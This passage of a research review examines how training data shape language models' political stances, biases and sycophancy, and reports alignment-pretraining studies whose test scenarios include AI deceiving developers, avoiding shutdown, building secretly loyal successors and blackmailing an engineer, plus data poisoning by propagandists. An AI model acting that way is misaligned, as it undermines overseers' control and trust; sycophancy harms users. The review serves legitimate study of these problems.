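$$S_{\text{model}}(p) = \frac{1}{|J_p|}\sum_{j\in J_p} a_{p,j}\,r_j$$

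where $J_p$ is the set of statements that bear on the policy, and $a_{p,j}$ is 1 if agreeing with statement $j$ means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The model's response $r_j$ runs from −1 for consistent disagreement to 1 for consistent agreement. A model that wavers, or that agrees with a statement and its negation equally often, scores near zero.

The researchers then correlated the eight scores for each model with the eight scores for its training data:

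| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after SFT | SFT data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | DPO data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

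The average correlation is 0.88, but five of the seven correlations come from Olmo 3. Counting each model family once lowers the average to 0.82. The result for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, is not statistically significant.

### Why the correlation proves less than it seems to

Each correlation has only eight data points, so the intervals are wide. More seriously, the correlation can be high even if a model does not follow the details of its data, because every dataset favored the left's side on all eight policies. The left usually supports four of these policies, and the right usually supports the other four.

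A hypothetical model that leaned left by the same amount on every issue, regardless of its corpus, would have the same positive score on four issues and the same negative score on the other four. Its correlation with RefinedWeb, based on document counts, would be 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon2's. The correlations therefore mainly show that the data and the models both lean left. Scoring the data and the models by how far left they lean on each issue, and then correlating those scores, would test whether models lean furthest left where their data do. One hint that they might is that the stance on law and order is the weakest in both the data and most of the models.

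For the same reason, a model would match almost any of the corpora. The stances of the four datasets used before post-training correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and the stances of RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon2 would therefore match the Pile about as well as it matches RefinedWeb, the corpus it trained on. The corpora still differ in degree. RefinedWeb and the Pile, which were less curated, differed significantly from the Olmo datasets on foreign policy and free-market economics.

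The correlations also cannot separate the influence of pretraining from that of later training. The post-training data contain less political text, but that text is more lopsided. The stance was significantly stronger in the SFT data than in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and in the DPO data on three. An aligned model that leans left could have acquired that lean at any of these stages.

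The best evidence that the slant comes from pretraining is that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions, though its answers were less consistent and it had no significant stance on two issues. Because mid-training included chatbot text, the slant might come from other models rather than from human-written web text. No other family in the study allows this comparison, because Pythia has no post-trained version and Falcon2's post-trained version was also trained on images.

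Ceron and colleagues warn that their correlations do not show that changing the data would shift a model's stances proportionally. They want developers to document what the data contain so that others can trace the resulting behavior to its source. They do not recommend equal amounts of left- and right-leaning text. They think real neutrality is impossible, because giving every opinion an equal chance could mean giving one to defenses of Nazism.

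### Supreme Court cases

Xu and colleagues studied US Supreme Court cases and found that the answers of two OLMo models correlated significantly more strongly with their training corpus, an earlier version of Dolma, than with the surveyed opinions of Democrats, Republicans or the public as a whole. This result is less open to the objection that the models have a general left lean, because models that simply leaned left should have agreed with the Democrats. The comparison also uses 32 cases instead of eight issues.

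The researchers found the documents for each case by searching for keywords such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. Llama 3 70B, one of the eight models under study, also rated the documents. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's, so its own bias could have affected the scores. If that bias shifted its ratings of ambiguous documents, the corpora would appear to agree with models trained on similar text.

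Other results were less clear. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with a public approximation of its corpus and at 0.48 with Democrats, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4o's answers also matched the public corpora better than they matched any group of people, although OpenAI has not disclosed the model's training data. The researchers found no significant correlation with OLMo's post-training data, but only 15 of the 32 cases appeared in the fine-tuning set and 10 in the preference set, too few to conclude that post-training had no effect.

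### Training models on partisan text

Researchers can test for an effect directly by training a model on partisan text and checking whether its opinions change. Feng, Park and colleagues did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit, which gave them six corpora of similar size. They continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus.

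The researchers placed the models on the political compass, a popular online test with 62 statements. It has a social scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic scale from left to right. Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. In the largest shift, left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were small. On average, the Reddit corpora changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and the news corpora changed it by 0.64. Training on more text and for longer did not push the model to either extreme.

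Feng and colleagues also built hate-speech detectors from the retrained versions of RoBERTa. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 percent on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 percent for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning version scored higher, with 86.9 percent to 86.2. The differences are small, but removing potentially hateful posts from the training text did not prevent them.

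These experiments show that partisan text can shift a model's opinions, at least when the model is trained on it last and in concentrated form. The same text might have less effect when mixed into trillions of other tokens. The political compass is also a crude measure. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it centers on Western debates and that critics object to its vague statements and unclear scoring.

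### State media in the corpus

A government that controls the media can influence training text by publishing its own message widely and by censoring others. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for this influence in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made largely from Common Crawl. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping. Then they searched the corpus for documents that shared long passages with these articles.

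About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese portion and some 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent depending on the keyword, so the overall percentage greatly understates how much of the text on a sensitive subject may come from the state.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other sites, so a developer who blocked or counted only official sites would miss them.

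Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted by website, which let them cover many more languages. They found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open web corpora. Their definition of state media includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT.

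State media made up only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025, after a peak of about 0.6 percent in 2017. In languages with less web text, the share could be far larger:

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
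| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Among English-language state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Part of this rise reflects a change in classification. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings had just reclassified the American government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

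The sharp increase after mid-2024 came instead from independent outlets blocking web crawlers. The number of their pages crawled fell several-fold, while controlled outlets mostly stayed open. Developers who respect these blocks may therefore unintentionally collect a more government-controlled selection of state media.

A model does not necessarily learn from everything in a crawl. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation, but researchers could not get Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce the text, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines the risk that propagandists could plant text on the web for developers to collect.

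Waight and colleagues found direct evidence that commercial models have learned from Chinese state media. They gave the models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of this material, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases. This rate was at least as high as the rate for phrases typical of Chinese web text in general.

### How state media change a model's answers

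To test for an effect on opinions, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a model trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on government-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted news by topic and date, and a third on a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave all three the same standard post-training in English.

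When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 scripted news articles gave a more favorable answer than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time. Training on unscripted news or web text also made answers more favorable, but less so. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web text said yes. The version trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

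This is stronger evidence than a correlation between corpus and model. Because the scripted and unscripted articles covered the same topics and dates, neither the Chinese language nor the subject matter can easily explain the difference in their effects. The effect also persisted after post-training, although the English examples used in that stage may have done little to change what the model wrote in Chinese. The 80 percent figure measures how often an answer became more favorable, not by how much. As in the partisan experiments, the added text was concentrated at the end of pretraining.

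The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese. If commercial models had learned from state media in the same way, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. Nine research assistants compared unlabeled pairs of answers, translated into one language, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they picked that answer about half the time.

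Waight and colleagues then extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models were more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. This pattern is consistent with an effect of state media, but countries with less press freedom differ in other ways too. Their citizens may censor themselves or sincerely support their government, and either would make local text more favorable even without state-written articles. The researchers accept that the results of each of their studies have other possible explanations, and they base their conclusion on all the studies together.

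Messing, a coauthor of the paper, later repeated the audits with newer models. The correlation between press freedom and favorable answers in the local language was −0.89, and every model was still more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was overwhelmingly favorable in both languages, so for models like it, the gap between languages is a poor measure of the size of the slant.

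Waight and colleagues point out that a company could also close the gap between languages without removing state media's influence on the model. Its system could translate every question internally, so that users got the same answer in any language.

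## What changes when the pretraining data are changed

The experiments with partisan text and state media added the new text only at the end of pretraining. A stricter test is to train models from scratch on corpora that differ in one known way. This is expensive because every corpus needs its own training run. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) put the cost of each model in *Alignment Pretraining* at about $35,000, even though the models were small by current standards.

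### Pretraining with preferences

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment of this kind, tested whether developers could build human preferences into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards. The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. A classifier scored every sentence for toxic language, such as insults and threats, and the researchers compared several ways of using the scores.

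One was filtering, which discarded the most toxic documents. Another, conditional training, kept them but put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence. An ordinary model learns a blend of the two kinds of text:

$$p(x) = p(\text{good})\,p(x\mid\text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(x\mid\text{bad})$$

Conditional training teaches the model to distinguish text marked "good" from the rest. The model could still learn about language from toxic sentences, but little toxicity appeared in its output because the researchers generated text after the "good" marker. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model did about as well on standard tests as an ordinary one. Filtering also reduced unwanted text, but on two of the study's three tasks it reduced general ability more than conditional training did.

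Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the correction could start later in training. In a parallel experiment on leaks of personal information, the leak score rose from 0.0013 with markers throughout training to 0.0018 when they began halfway and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. Starting earlier also meant training on more marked text, so the benefit may have come from the amount of marked text rather than the timing.

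### Text about AI systems

Developers usually instruct a chatbot to act as an AI assistant, and its pretraining data contain many descriptions of how AI systems behave, from science fiction to research on deceptive models. Tice and colleagues tested whether a model learns its own behavior from these descriptions, much as it might learn a stereotype about any other group. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data.

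They compared four corpora. The first was ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed the 9.3 percent of the pretraining data that was about AI or menacing nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000. The other two added about 1 percent of synthetic documents to the ordinary corpus. In these documents, AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly in one corpus and well in the other.

The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each question offered an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents showing the aligned action in similar situations and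 about 2,800 showing the misaligned one. The remaining 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the article questions. The last column is for post-trained models whose instructions described them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Base model | Post-trained | Post-trained, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
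| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned AI added in mid-training only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned AI added in a short final stage | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned AI added in mid-training only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned AI added in a short final stage | 1% | 15% | 9% |

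Adding documents about well-behaved AI throughout training lowered the base model's rate from 45 to 9 percent. The rate on the textbook questions fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had not simply memorized answers to particular situations.

With a starting figure of 45 percent, the ordinary base model was close to having no preference between aligned and misaligned actions. A model that always picked the first option would score 50 percent, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. The base model also had the strongest tendency to favor one answer position, which may explain part of its gap with the filtered model. The documents about well-behaved AI gave the model a preference for aligned actions, rather than removing a strong preference for misaligned ones. Only the late additions of misaligned text produced a clear preference for misaligned actions.

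### What remained after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with two passes over Olmo 3 Instruct's 2.15 million fine-tuning conversations and one over its preference pairs. The model trained with aligned documents throughout still chose the misaligned action 13 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the ordinary model. Effects of pretraining data that persist through post-training can therefore help a developer.

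The benefit of filtering did not persist as well after post-training. The filtered model's advantage over the ordinary one shrank from 14 percentage points to 4, or to 6 with the added instructions, because post-training improved the ordinary model's performance but did not change the filtered model's.

The model trained on misaligned documents throughout ended up better than both, at 27 percent. The same kind of documents had the opposite effect when they came late, leaving the post-trained models at about 45 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target, but they cannot fully explain these patterns. They trained only one model on each corpus, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

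Post-training also made the models with aligned documents somewhat worse. The researchers attribute this to the safety examples used in post-training, which mostly concerned dangerous or offensive requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. More suitable examples might narrow the gaps between the models further. Olmo 3 7B and OLMo 2 7B, which were not trained on the added documents, scored 13 and 8 percent with the same instructions. They differ from the experimental models in many other ways, but a low score evidently does not require alignment pretraining.

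Including the aligned documents throughout training lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49 to 45 percent. The documents also did not stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned when later fine-tuning taught it to give risky advice. Coauthor Kyle O'Brien has since described the results of follow-up work on this problem as modestly positive.

### Larger models and realistic tests

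In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), Tomek Korbak and other researchers tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, they trained one copy on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training in subjects such as mathematics and coding, but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

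On the original questions, the three models ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. The two models with extra documents scored about the same on five of seven tests of chat behavior, and each did better on one of the other two. Both did at least as well as the model without extra documents. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that invite cheating, they did not differ significantly on average.

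OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent subject, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. This would also fit the surprising improvement in the model that Tice and colleagues trained on misaligned documents. OpenAI's experiment covered only mid-training, so it doesn't show whether text spread throughout pretraining would have a more general effect.

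Anthropic reported better results two months later. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, and stories about AI characters who behave admirably. They tested for blackmail in a fictional situation where an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. A large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although they were not about blackmail. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

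Their explanation is that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when a situation is unlike its safety training. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Post-training may therefore have improved the character called Claude more than it changed the model's general expectations about AI.

Anthropic's results may differ from OpenAI's partly because Anthropic's stories narrated the characters' reasons as well as their actions. The two also differed in the amount of text and the later training. Tice and colleagues found that stories with friendly AI companions had much less effect than documents about specific high-stakes choices, so fiction alone is not a reliable remedy.

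It is also unclear how well the improvement persists through other kinds of training. Kutasov and colleagues found that it lasted through reinforcement learning, but they had chosen tasks that reward harmless behavior. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* objected that training for helpfulness or capability might gradually undo it. Claude Opus 4.5 went through full production training and never chose blackmail in Anthropic's tests, but many other parts of its training had also changed, so its score is not enough to tell whether the improvement persisted.

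#### The same fine-tuning, different values

A related experiment at Anthropic bears more directly on political bias. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

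The fine-tuning data fit both explanations, so the earlier documents determined which value the model generalized. If ordinary pretraining text works the same way, a developer could inspect every fine-tuning example and still be unable to predict what values the model would learn from them.

The researchers also used this method to reduce harmful behavior by AI agents, and found that it needed far fewer examples than fine-tuning alone to achieve the same result. But for one of their two models, fine-tuning on enough examples with written reasoning reduced misbehavior to near zero with or without the earlier documents. The influence of earlier text may therefore fade under heavy post-training.

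Geodesic Research, the group behind the original study, now says that alignment pretraining does not fully solve the problems that production post-training creates. It has mostly moved from full pretraining to mid-training. This lets it work with larger models, and developers told the group that mid-training would be easier to adopt. In a follow-up that resembles conditional training, Young and other Geodesic researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that describe AI systems as misaligned only in a special mode. They report that they could largely confine misaligned behavior to that mode.

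### The case for keeping some toxic text

If early exposure to bad behavior can make it easier to correct, deleting all the bad text from a corpus may be a mistake. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, make this argument for toxicity. They start from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

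$$E_i = \max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Suppose a developer reduces toxicity by shifting the model's activity one unit along the toxicity direction. If the entanglement is 0.8, some other concept also shifts by 0.8 units, which may damage the model's other abilities. If the entanglement is 0.4, that shift is half as large.

In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others. Adding examples of it reduced its entanglement to about the level of the others. Li and colleagues reason that toxicity will likewise be more entangled with other features in a model trained on very little toxic text, so suppressing it will do more harm.

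To test this, they trained models of 1 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a filtered web corpus, and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for its offensive posts. They then tried several ways to reduce toxicity, including steering, which shifts the model's activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. The table compares a model trained without 4chan text with one whose corpus was 10 percent 4chan. Both models received prompts that include toxic statements about 13 demographic groups. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss means that the model predicts ordinary text less well.

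| Treatment | Clean: toxicity | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
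| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The fairest comparison is at a similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 8.2, while strong steering of the clean model, at slightly higher loss, gave 19.8. But this advantage disappeared on a second set of prompts, where the same comparison gave 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean model.

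The added toxic text helped DPO a lot but supervised fine-tuning very little. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10 percent of the pretraining data, and it rose at higher percentages. Li and colleagues warn that other developers would have to find the right amount for their own models. In a much larger corpus, the toxic text that gets past ordinary filters might already be enough.

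The evidence for the mechanism is less direct in these models than in the toy one. Simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan data. This suggests that the model represents toxicity more clearly, but it does not measure how much that representation overlaps with other concepts.

### When filtering helps and when it backfires

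Harmful text can be rewritten instead of deleted or left unchanged, as Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did in *Safety Pretraining*. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.

In one study, researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and gave them all the same safety training, after which nearly all harmful requests failed. They then fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics, which can weaken earlier safety training, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The model pretrained on unfiltered text complied 38.8 percent of the time, but the one pretrained on only the safest documents complied more often, at 43.8 percent. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text lowered the rate to 33.6 percent, adding examples of refusals lowered it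 to 25.1 percent, and adding moral lessons to 20.0 percent. Marking unsafe text as well, and having the model avoid continuations likely to lead to the marker, lowered it to about 8 percent.

These results support explaining harmful material to a model, which is different from training it on raw 4chan posts. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that timing also matters. With ordinary text generation, the safest base models had trained on safe text alone for the first 20 to 60 percent of pretraining before getting the rewritten text and refusals. Models trained only on safe text throughout were the least safe.

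Filtering works better when the goal is to remove knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing a technical subject such as medicine from pretraining made it easier to train a model to refuse questions about it. The proposed reason is that, to refuse such questions, the model only has to tell unfamiliar material from familiar. To recognize toxicity, it has to recognize when familiar words form an insult, which is harder if it has rarely seen them used that way.

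Keeping bad examples in the pretraining data also carries a risk if someone later fine-tunes the model on more of them. In experiments with synthetic data, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining from about a third to all of them, then fine-tuned the models on misaligned answers in one narrow area. As the pretraining share increased, the rate of misaligned answers in other areas rose from about 7 to 15 percent on the hardest task but hardly changed on the easiest.

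None of these experiments measured whether filtering changes occupational stereotypes or political stances. If the entanglement argument is right, it applies mainly to concepts that are rare in the corpus. The association between men and engineering is common, so a model should already represent it well, and keeping more such text would only strengthen the skew. Filtering out toxic text can also make existing social biases worse, as it did in two 2021 studies that Korbak and colleagues cite. This can happen when a filter also removes harmless text by or about minority groups.

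## Biases that later training adds or reduces

Pretraining data can shape an aligned model's biases, but some biases hardly appear until later training. To find out which stage caused a bias, researchers have to vary the stages separately or test the model between them.

### Swapping the instruction data

Two chatbots from different developers usually differ in both their base models and their fine-tuning data, so a difference in bias could come from either. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky separated these two sources in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with a method they call cross-tuning. They took the base models OLMo 7B and T5 11B, which are normally fine-tuned on the instruction datasets Tulu 2 and Flan respectively, and fine-tuned each model on both datasets. The two models trained on Flan should have similar biases if the biases come from the instruction data, while the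 two OLMo models should if they come from the base model. The researchers repeated each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 12 models.

The researchers tested 32 cognitive biases, using pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer. To test anchoring, they asked the model what share of a budget to allocate, with and without first asking whether the share should exceed 74 percent. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model errs in the same direction as people.

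The clearest result concerned belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable and not by its logic. These are the scores on logically valid arguments for all 12 models:

| Base model | Fine-tuned on Tulu 2 | Fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 |
| T5 11B | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 |

The direction of the bias depended on the base model in every case, although neither base model had a significant bias on this test before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore made the bias appear, but something already in the base model determined its direction. The size of the framing effect also depended on the base model. It averaged 0.52 and 0.47 in the two sets of OLMo models and only 0.11 and 0.13 in the T5 models.

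The pattern was weaker across all 32 biases. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. On average, models with the same base were 11 percent closer together than models with different bases, and models with the same instruction data were 4 percent closer than models with different data. The base mattered more than the instruction data, but neither produced tight groups.

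A model's measured biases can vary by chance between training runs. In the OLMo models trained on Tulu 2, the standard deviation between random seeds averaged about 0.10, while the average size of the biases was about 0.11. The score for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53 with one seed and 0.27 with another. Accuracy on a general knowledge test hardly changed between the same runs. A developer who fine-tunes a model once and finds such a bias cannot tell whether the data or chance produced it.

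The researchers found the same grouping by base model in six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Those six had gone through full fine-tuning. In their own 12 experimental models, the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited how much the instruction data could change the models. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the influence of the base model includes more than its corpus. The result may not extend to social bias, because the average score for stereotyping, one of the 32 biases, was close to zero in every combination.

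### Sycophancy and other cues

Sycophancy is the best candidate for a bias that later training creates. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues studied it and related biases in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. They used seven kinds of cue, including a user's remark that the answer is C, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier turn in which the model had already chosen C. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

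The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue. The table shows how often the model switched to the wrong answer the cue pointed to, as a share of the cases in which it either made that switch or kept the right answer.

| Model family | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 50% |
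| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 24% |

The contrast is large except in Qwen2.5, but some of it may be because base models are bad at this kind of test. A model that always answered "A" would seem to resist every cue on questions where A was correct. The Llama base model had only about 3,200 usable cases, compared with 12,700 for its aligned version, so it evidently answered many questions wrongly or unclearly even without a cue.

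#### Probing the base models

A base model might also register a cue internally without acting on it. To check, Gupta and colleagues used a probe, a simple test of whether a model's internal activity contains some piece of information. They recorded the activity at the last token of each prompt and averaged it separately for cases where the model followed the cue and cases where it resisted. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

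$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{followed}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{followed}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}} \rVert}$$

The probe scores a new case by how far the model's activity lies along $d$. Its accuracy is the probability that a case where the model followed the cue scores higher than one where it resisted, so 0.5 is chance. In the aligned models, the probe's average accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.82 on sets of questions the researchers had not used to compute $d$.

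Most base models followed cues too rarely to provide enough examples for a probe. The researchers therefore sorted the prompts by whether the aligned version had followed the cue, ran them through the base model and built the probe from the base model's activity. Because some questions might be harder than others, they also ran the probe on the same questions without the cue.

When the cue was a user's suggested answer, the probe reached 0.70 in the base models, compared with 0.54 after the researchers removed the cue. For five other kinds of cue, the probe averaged 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it, which is almost no difference. The seventh kind had too little data for this test. Pretraining apparently led the base models to encode a user's stated opinion, and later training made their answers depend on it.

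The direction also affects what aligned models do. Subtracting it from their activity restored the right answer in 7 to 20 percent of the cases where they had followed a cue, so most of the errors remained. Subtracting a random direction restored under 5 percent. At the strengths used, at least 90 percent of the answers that had been right stayed right.

#### When the change happens

In OLMo 2, most of the increase in sycophancy came before preference training, although sycophancy is often blamed on human raters who reward agreement. The share of initially correct answers that switched to the cued answer rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The direction the probe found at that stage was already close to the final model's. Only OLMo 2 had released checkpoints that allowed this comparison, so other models may differ.

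Qwen2.5 may be an exception because its developers used earlier aligned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the base model behaves like an aligned one, but they could not test the idea. If they are right, a bias that post-training creates in one model can enter the next through pretraining, and someone who tested only the later model would attribute the bias to the wrong stage.

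### Agreeing with stereotypes

Post-training can also make a model more likely to agree with stereotypes. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained three Pythia models and Llama 7B on about 100,000 examples from a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then applied either PPO or DPO. At each stage, they tested whether the models agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups.

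The share of statements the models agreed with rose from less than 40 percent to more than 80 percent, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest sycophancy as the cause, since training a model to be helpful may make it more likely to agree with whatever a user says.

Another of their results fits this explanation. They gave the models descriptions of immoral actions and asked whether each one was against human morality. The share of wrong "no" answers fell from 57 percent to about 40 percent, which they count as an ethical improvement. But "yes" was always the right answer on this test and the biased answer on the other, so a model that simply said yes more often would seem both more ethical and more prejudiced. To rule this out, the tests would need to include descriptions of innocent actions and statements that contradict the stereotypes.

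This may explain why Yahia and colleagues saw so little change in post-training. Their scores compare the probabilities of two sentences, so a tendency to say yes does not affect them. A model could keep the same associations through post-training while becoming much more likely to endorse them when asked.

### How political stances change in post-training

Early research on models' opinions mostly compared finished models with opinion polls, as Santurkar and colleagues did in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). That comparison cannot show when a model acquired its opinions. Bhatia and colleagues measured models' stances throughout post-training and traced most of the change during that period to supervised fine-tuning.

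The fine-tuning data help explain why models became more neutral after training on WildChat and more supportive after training on Alpaca. GPT-4o labeled 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat as neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca as supporting the position in question. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, an aligned chatbot known for neutral replies, so the new models probably learned their neutrality from it. Developers built both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, with no political aim.

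To build their preference data with clear differences in values, the researchers had a Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. One version of the dataset preferred the supporting answers and the other preferred the opposing ones. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on each version, with these results for immigration:

- PPO changed the probability of a supportive answer by no more than 2 percentage points, whichever side the data preferred. A weaker KL penalty allowed larger shifts.
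- DPO raised that probability by 53 points when the data preferred support, which the fine-tuned model already leaned toward. When the data preferred opposition, the model moved only part of the way, and opposition did not become its main stance.
- SimPO raised it by 15 points when the data preferred support.

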